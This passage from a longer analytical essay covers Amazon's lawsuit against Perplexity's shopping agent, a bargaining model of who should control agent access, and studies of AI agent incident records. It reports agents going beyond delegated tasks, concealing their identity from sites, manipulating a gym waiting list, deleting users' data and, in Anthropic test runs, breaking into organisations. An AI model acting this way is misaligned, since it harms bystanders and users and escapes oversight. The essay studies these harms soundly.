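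Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't navigate a store on its own, and that Perplexity's servers were directing the agent. Smith thought none of the earlier cases fitted well. In the Power Ventures case, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook.

Two other considerations supported the result. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. And if Perplexity's access to Amazon was a crime, the customers who asked for it might be accomplices, but Smith doubted that Congress had meant to make people criminals for shopping this way.

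### What the appeals court left open

The court did not decide whether the user's permission was enough. It found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed anything, so it didn't need to decide whose authorization Perplexity would have needed. Smith also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as accessing Amazon's servers itself, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law for what the Assistant does. Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers.

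This result protects the company that makes a user's agent by treating the agent's visit as the user's own act, but a user who has agreed to terms that forbid agents may then be the one breaking them. The same reasoning seems to apply more clearly to someone running OpenClaw on a laptop, because no company operates the agent for them.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin (2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*), the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

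At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had cut some of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The August ruling depended on which computers communicated with Amazon's and who controlled them, so new evidence on either point could still change the outcome.

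### Why the user should decide

The simplest argument for the user is that the agent only does what the customer may already do, such as search the store, read their own order history and buy a kettle. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent only exercises a right its user already has, so there should be a strong presumption against blocking it. They want platforms to restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and to use the least restrictive means that works.

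A platform's veto also protects its business. Perplexity said Amazon objects because agents "don’t have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon also builds its own shopping agents, and The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) notes that customers' agents could buy from other shops instead, costing Amazon sales and advertising revenue. These motives don't make Amazon's safety concerns false, but they are a reason to ask for evidence.

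Pattison and colleagues add that agents could help users act together by finding shared grievances, comparing the small print and coordinating complaints or departures. Suppose a shop wrongly charges 100,000 customers 4 each, and getting the money back takes half an hour. Hardly anyone will bother, and the shop will keep nearly 400,000. If agents could spot and contest the charge with almost no effort, most customers would get their money back, and the shop would have little reason to try it again.

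The same agents could also contest correct charges, which would take their users almost no effort but use a good deal of the shop's staff time. Stenberg's maintainers had this problem with reports about curl. Pattison and colleagues also list collusion and cascading failures among agents as risks. But a shop that can block every agent can block those with fair complaints, and a customer with a valid claim for 4 would then have to spend half an hour pursuing it, as before.

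### Why Amazon should be able to refuse

A right to do something in person doesn't always include a right to send someone else. A restaurant can offer an all-you-can-eat buffet because people get full. A diner who sent a machine that never got full would be relying on the same offer, but the restaurant set its price for human appetites. Online shops similarly let customers look at as many pages as they like, but an agent can look at thousands.

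This argument better supports limiting how fast agents browse than banning them. Load on Amazon's systems plays little part in Smith's opinion, but it has mattered in other cases. Pattison and colleagues cite one from 2000 in which a court barred a company from searching eBay with software that accounted for about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. One visitor of that size may do no damage, but each additional one increases the load.

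Security is a better reason to refuse. An outsider who hijacks a shopping agent gets into an account that holds payment details and addresses. Amazon alleges in its complaint, quoted in JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, that Comet's security weaknesses endanger Amazon's customers. The appeals court found the evidence thin. Perplexity said that Amazon's expert hadn't fully reproduced the risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the dangers in the expert's statement involved a shopping site other than Amazon, and none involved Amazon itself.

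Amazon's evidence of financial loss had a different weakness. Chesney counted the hours that employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Amazon would have avoided most of these costs by letting Comet in, so they aren't evidence that Comet would have done any damage once it had access. The appeals court didn't rule on this point.

The argument that an agent spoils the shopping experience seems weaker still. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. If so, the customer who chose to use it bears the loss and can stop using it.

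Amazon made a broader argument in September 2026, when it blocked Muse, a new personal agent from Meta. A spokesperson said that apps that buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Under this argument, a business can refuse an agent without proving that it causes harm, just as a restaurant can refuse to work with a delivery app without showing that its couriers are dangerous.

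According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Meta says that Muse can't see users' passwords, asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and runs in a secure virtual machine, and that a second agent approves anything it sends online. These precautions could well prevent some harm to others. But the confirmation prompt goes to the user, who already wants the purchase, and not to Amazon.

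### A model of who should control access

*Delegation Rights* compares three arrangements: the platform decides, the user decides, or the user decides provided the agent meets a safety standard. In its model, a user, a company that provides the agent, and a platform each first invest in working with the others. The user sets up tasks and ways of monitoring them, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform builds things like fraud detection. They can't settle these investments by contract beforehand. Afterwards they bargain over the value the agent creates.

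Each party's share of that value is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the three could join. The first part of the main proposition is that users and providers invest too little in useful agents when the platform decides. The second is that letting the user decide raises that investment but doesn't by itself give the provider the right incentive to reduce risks to other people.

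A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a provider must spend 45 to make its agent work well in a shop, and the agent then creates value of 120. That value requires both the user and the provider, and also the shop if it can refuse the agent. In that case, each of the three adds 120 if it joins last and nothing otherwise, so each gets an equal share of 40. The provider would lose 5, so it doesn't build the agent, even though doing so would make the three 75 better off in total.

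Economists call this hold-up. The provider has spent the 45 by the time bargaining starts, so the shop can demand a third of the value without contributing to the cost. If the user has a right to send the agent in, the shop's agreement adds no value and its share falls to zero. The user and the provider then get 60 each, so the provider makes a profit of 15 and builds the agent.

Suppose the agent also causes an expected loss of 30, of which 6 falls on the user and 24 on the shop's other customers. A safeguard costing the provider 10 would prevent all of it. Without the safeguard, the user and the provider share 114, and the provider's profit is 12. With it, they share 120, but the provider's profit falls to 5, so the provider leaves it out. Even a perfect agreement between them wouldn't help, because the safeguard saves the two of them 6 and costs 10.

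| Who decides | What the provider does | Provider's profit | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | Doesn't build the agent | 0 | 0 |
| The user | Builds it without the safeguard | 12 | 45 |
| The user, but only for agents with the safeguard | Builds it with the safeguard | 5 | 65 |

The last row is what *Delegation Rights* calls certified delegation. A platform can't turn away a certified agent merely for being automated, but it can still refuse an agent that fails the certification standard. The standard would include the user's explicit authorization, the user's ability to revoke it, records that others can check, limits on request rates, and care with data.

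A veto is sometimes better than user control. In the example, if the expected loss to other customers were above 69 instead of 24, and the provider still left out the safeguard, people would be better off overall without the agent. *Delegation Rights* similarly finds that platform control is more attractive where third-party risks, identity protection or the privacy of people's social connections matter most, and that user control is more attractive where most of the value comes from what users and providers contribute.

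A standard can also be too demanding. The provider in the example would give up if meeting it cost more than 15, so a platform that wrote its own standard could regain its veto by making compliance that expensive.

### Whether the model fits Amazon and Perplexity

The hold-up argument depends on investments losing much of their value if one platform refuses access. Comet is a general browser, and many personal agents use general browsers too. If Amazon refuses Comet, Perplexity loses one very large shop, but most of its work is still useful elsewhere. The argument is stronger if refusal becomes normal, because a general agent is worth little if most of the sites its user wants to visit are closed to it.

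It also requires that the parties be unable to agree beforehand. Delivery apps sign contracts with restaurants before the first order, and Amazon's comparison suggests that Perplexity should do the same. Two large companies could probably agree on a contract, but a person whose agent visits forty small shops in an evening couldn't negotiate with each one.

In the simplified version, the shop also refuses agents only as a way of bargaining for a share. A shop with its own competing agent might keep others out whatever they offered. The veto would then be worse than the model implies, because no payment would get a useful agent in.

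Certification is also difficult, because someone has to verify that the agent is safe. Checking whether an agent respects a limit on requests is easy, but checking that it won't do something rare and harmful is much harder, as Anthropic's test runs suggest. *Delegation Rights* includes simulations in which certification does better than either alternative, but they aren't meant as estimates for any real dispute.

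### Refusing an agent and finding out afterwards

Amazon's consent matters partly because Amazon can give or withhold it. Requiring both the user and the platform to agree works like Amazon's two-person rule for its engineers. If they judge independently, the earlier 15.9% chance that one actor wrongly approves an action worth −1 falls to 2.5%, but an action worth +1 would also go ahead less often, 71% of the time instead of 84%. These figures are for a platform that wants what is best for everyone. A platform that is also protecting its advertising will refuse more often.

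A platform can't refuse an agent it doesn't recognise. Amazon says that Muse, like Comet, doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon has the staff to detect such agents anyway, but the gym whose booking system Andrew Bird's agent manipulated probably didn't. When an agent conceals what it is, a business that could have refused it finds out afterwards, if at all. Pattison and colleagues, who favour the user, also think that agents should declare their purpose and who authorized them.

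Even if agents identify themselves, someone has to decide whether they may use a site whose owner has neither allowed nor refused them. Amazon wants agents to stay out until a business opts in. It says its own tool for buying from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is a weaker requirement. Both rules let a shop refuse agents. But under an opt-in rule, a small shop that would have welcomed agents may lose sales because nobody asked it, while an opt-out rule leaves a shop that has never heard of them to deal with them before it can refuse.

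The person at the top of Bird's waiting list could not refuse, and neither could Scott Shambaugh when MJ Rathbun published its article about him. An Amazon customer's friends are in the same position, because the account may hold the home address of every friend the customer has sent a present to. If an agent leaks those addresses, the friends can object only after they find out. A court might award them compensation, but that wouldn't mean they had agreed.

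A platform can sometimes refuse on such people's behalf. If the gym had been able to recognise agents and keep them out, the member at the top of the list would have kept their place. But a platform's interests only partly match theirs. For example, an agent that ignores advertisements costs Amazon money but does the customer's friends no harm, while one that leaks the friends' addresses may cost Amazon very little. Amazon's permission also wouldn't mean that the friends had agreed. When an agent sends an email or posts on its own blog, there may be no platform checking it. Someone who gets an unwanted message from an agent can block the sender, but only after the first message has arrived.

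## What incident records show about who is harmed

A few well-known cases can't show how often an agent's mistakes hurt its own user and how often they hurt somebody else. Researchers have collected hundreds of AI incidents, but none of the main collections separates harm to an agent's user from harm to third parties. Adding a column to the databases to record who was harmed wouldn't be enough to fix this.

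### 695 failures at two levels of autonomy

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University started from 3,754 records in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which also covers algorithms and automation. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot", which produced 950 records after they removed duplicates. They then dropped 255 that had no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure between an agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695.

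Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over in their search, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 228 and found roughly three-quarters of the relevant records in the databases.

The databases are also incomplete. One has 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six appear in both. If each database found incidents independently, the first probably holds about three-eighths of all such incidents, which would make the total about 53. Together the two hold 30. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the true total is probably higher, because both databases rely on the press and so tend to find the same well-publicised cases. Incidents that nobody made public would add to the total.

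Wang and colleagues coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in everything the agent contributed. They coded the other 242 as high autonomy, meaning that the agent made and acted on decisions while the user delegated, approved or watched. They define agents broadly. The low-autonomy group includes conversations with chatbots and an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m., and the high-autonomy group includes a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

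They found 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both levels. One incident can involve several.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Users couldn't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
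| People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Users couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Users came to depend on the agent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |
| The agent's behaviour drifted over time | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Old permissions spread to new activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
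| An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a human failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could undo or put right the damage | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Users couldn't see what the agent was doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |

The largest increase is in failures that left no time to intervene, as one would expect when an agent completes many steps between human decisions. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the sizes of these differences. The incidents span 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between old systems and new ones. The researchers also admit that all 12 kinds appear at both levels partly because they developed the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases.

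They give examples of harm to people who had never used the agent, including the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list, but don't say how many such people there were. They write only that the people harmed in the high-autonomy incidents "often had no interface to the agent". They noted who was affected in each incident they read, so a count may be possible.

Wang and colleagues also say that neither database records who bore the outcome. This is slightly overstated for the AI Incident Database, which names the parties harmed, as in the case of Nick Davidov's photographs, though the names alone don't show how a loss was divided.

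### A registry of agent incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and a real party suffered harm in 81 of those 336 (24%).

Kumar and colleagues warn that this figure describes their collection, not the risk of using agents, so it doesn't mean that an agent has a one in four chance of hurting someone. Their data for all 487 records show that the size of the figure depends mostly on how events become known.

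| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone found a flaw and disclosed it responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a problem | 86 | 3 |

Of the 336 records, 24% involve real harm, but that share depends on how much security researchers publish. If they had published half as much, the share would have been much higher, even though agents would have hurt the same people. One researcher's website supplied 75 of the records, none of them with real harm. Without that site the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it reaches 40%.

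Real harm is also more common in the registry's records of more autonomous agents, but most of this difference disappears when the records are separated by how they became public. Overall, real harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants and for agents that ask for approval, 24% for partly autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

| Level of autonomy | All records | Attacks in use and failures without an attacker | Disclosed flaws and demonstrations |
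|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Asks for approval | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Partly autonomous | 40 of 169 | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most records about assistants come from researchers who found a flaw before it hurt anyone, while most records about fully autonomous agents come from events in actual use. The registry has only two events in actual use for agents that ask for approval. This could be because approval prompts work, because few people use them, or because failures caught by a prompt never become public.

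Of the 81 records with real harm, 34 involved no attacker, so hijacking accounts for only part of the problem. The registry's published figures don't separate harm to users from harm to strangers, because a "real party" can be either. For 390 of the 487 records, the underlying reports contain no information on how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry contains.

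Counting records would be misleading about who is harmed, even if each record named the victim, because the registry gives an event one record however many people it hurt. In Wang and colleagues' collection, an agent that spent about $31 on eggs when its user had only asked it to find some is one incident, and so is an agent that exported the records of 45,000 customers of a financial firm. If a collection had nine cases like the first and one like the second, the user would be the victim in 90% of the records, but more than 99.9% of the people affected would be customers.

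### Counts that cover all kinds of AI

Some studies have counted the victims of AI in general, with conflicting results. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted the victims in 499 incidents by whether they had interacted directly with the system, and found that most incidents hurt people who had not.

That result is weak evidence about the careless use of agents, because 198 of the incidents involved malicious use, often deepfakes made for fraud, pornography or political deception. When the people harmed had interacted with the system directly, the cause was usually how developers had built or tested it, and the most common problem was that it invented facts. The harm in those cases was unintended, as it is when an agent misinterprets its instructions. But a chatbot's user can check a false statement before relying on it, while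 an agent may send the statement to someone else before its user has seen it.

Li and colleagues contrast their result with that of an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, who found that the vast majority of 639 incidents harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which the earlier study didn't examine separately. The methods also differed. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, whereas Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand and assumed the worst case when a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred.

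*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that 39% of incidents in the AI Incident Database harmed the public, 35% harmed users and 34% harmed vulnerable people. These groups overlap, and a vulnerable person may or may not be a user. *AI Harmonics* (2025) finds that users and vulnerable groups are harmed most often, but it is again unclear whether the vulnerable people were users.

The largest of these studies doesn't separate agents from other AI either. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told investors. They coded each victim as an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature. The "individual" category includes both users, such as a student whom Google's Gemini chatbot told to die, and non-users, such as a person the police wrongly arrested because of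 an AI system.

In the same study, malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 left after filtering, mainly because nobody had named a company in many of the malicious cases. Allmendinger and colleagues also follow the EU's AI Act in not treating private users of AI as deployers, so a person who lets OpenClaw act alone at home would not appear in their data as a responsible party.

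### Ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what agents normally do, whereas incident databases start from failures. It covers 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

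That is still about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, though most of them may have been what the user wanted. Irreversibility is also a poor guide to who gets hurt. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which reaches a third party, but erasing one's own hard drive is also irreversible and may affect only the owner. A reversible action can hurt strangers, as when car-rental customers arrived before PocketOS had its data back. The most useful figure would be the share of actions that were irreversible, affected someone else and had no human involved, but the published percentages show only that it is between zero and 0.8%.

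These numbers are also uncertain for other reasons. Claude, Anthropic's own model, labeled each action in isolation. Some actions were probably simulated. Long coding sessions count for more than short errands because they contain many more actions. A customer's staff may also have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were still watching. Watching helps when a mistake unfolds over several minutes, but Jer Crane lost his database in nine seconds.

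Users presumably grant an agent more autonomy because they have seen it work well, but they mainly see how its work affects them. If its mistakes harm strangers who never complain, the user's trust will grow as if it had made none.

In a later report, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months. Wang and colleagues' 242 high-autonomy incidents come from a decade of records covering every company. Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a meaningful incident rate, but clearly very few runs leave a public record. Either very few runs go badly wrong or very few serious failures become public, and we can't tell which from incident databases.

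### Which way the records lean

Incident collections leave out uneventful runs, so they make failure look more common than it is. This omission doesn't distort the share of harm that falls on the user, because those runs harm neither the user nor anyone else.

The share is distorted when users' losses and other people's losses reach the records at different rates. Let s be the user's true share, r the fraction of harm to users that gets recorded, and t the fraction of harm to third parties that does. The share in the records is then

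s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·t).

Suppose users bear half of all losses, but 2% of their losses are recorded and only 0.5% of other people's. Users will then account for 80% of recorded losses. Now suppose the records show an even split, and one kind of loss is up to ten times as likely to be recorded as the other, but nobody knows which. Users' true share could then be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

Some reporting biases make the user's share of the harm look too small. Many people who lose their own files have nobody to complain to and may be embarrassed, so they say nothing. Summer Yue and Davidov chose to post about their losses. Companies also rarely report their own incidents. Fewer than 2% of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' study were reported by the company responsible. A company can keep a mistake private if it harms only the company itself, but customers will notice if their bookings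 disappear. The press may also prefer a story about an agent that attacks a stranger to one about a lost draft, although it did cover the loss of Davidov's photographs.

Other biases make the user's share look too large. Users know they were running an agent and usually have screenshots or logs, whereas a stranger may see only a rude email or a cancelled reservation. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed. Even a stranger who suspects an agent may have nowhere to complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers, and found clear effects on third parties in 30 but a clear way to challenge an agent's action in only one. That one was a general proposal for AI design, not a description of a working agent. One person coded the documents, which weren't a representative sample, and companies may have procedures they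 don't publish. Still, an incident will probably go unreported if the victim has no notice of it and no complaints process to use.

Both databases also miss slow harms, because they define an incident as a single event. The hours that curl's maintainers spend reading reports would be hard to record as one event. Li and colleagues found a few visible cases of slow harm, such as magazines that closed their submission forms because they received so many AI-generated stories. They note that some slow harms fall on users instead, for example if relying on AI weakens their critical thinking.

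The records also cover only past incidents, while expected harm includes possible disasters that haven't happened. If one agent could cause an outcome that affected everybody, almost all of that harm would fall on third parties.

For personal agents, the biases that hide harm to strangers seem stronger than those that hide harm to users, so users' share of the harm is probably smaller than the records suggest. For companies' agents, the overall effect of the biases is harder to guess. Nobody has measured how strong any of them are.

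### What a sound measurement would need

More reporting alone wouldn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues point to NASA's collection of voluntary aviation reports, which NASA says can't be used to estimate the total number of incidents. A sound study would start with a random sample of agent runs, including those where nothing went wrong. For each run, it would record how much autonomy the user granted and every effect outside the user's files, such as a message, a purchase or a change to somebody else's account. Some weeks later, researchers would ask the user and the other people affected what happened, whether it harmed them and how.

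Companies that run the models hold much of the data needed to identify who is harmed. Anthropic's review of its test runs showed that these companies can also find victims who didn't know about the harm. But ordinary users' records are more private than test runs, and Anthropic says privacy rules stop it from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Contacting the recipient of an email would also reveal that an agent had written it.

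Wang and colleagues suggest that incident databases also record each agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it had taken since a human last gave input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the consequences. This would make recorded cases easier to compare, but it wouldn't help find cases missing from the databases.

Estimating how often the victim is the user would take a large sample of runs. If one run in 1,000 harms somebody, 100,000 runs would include about 100 harmful ones, enough for an estimate to within about ten percentage points. If the rate is one in 100,000, the same precision would take ten million runs.

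Estimating the user's share of the harm is harder still, because one rare disaster can outweigh all the other harm combined. Suppose 99% of harmful runs do 1 unit of harm, all to the user, and the other 1% do 1,000 units, all to strangers. The user's true share is about 9%. But a sample of 100 harmful runs has a 37% chance of including none that harm strangers, which would give an estimate of 100%.

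Researchers would also need to compare similar users doing similar tasks to isolate the effect of autonomy. People who switch off approvals tend to be more experienced, and in Anthropic's data, complex tasks had less human involvement than simple ones. A company could control for these differences by randomly assigning new users to a default that asks for approval or one that doesn't, then comparing the harm to each group and to the people their agents affected. The experiment would expose strangers to a risk they hadn't agreed to, but so does choosing one default for every user, which also leaves no comparison group for measuring the result.
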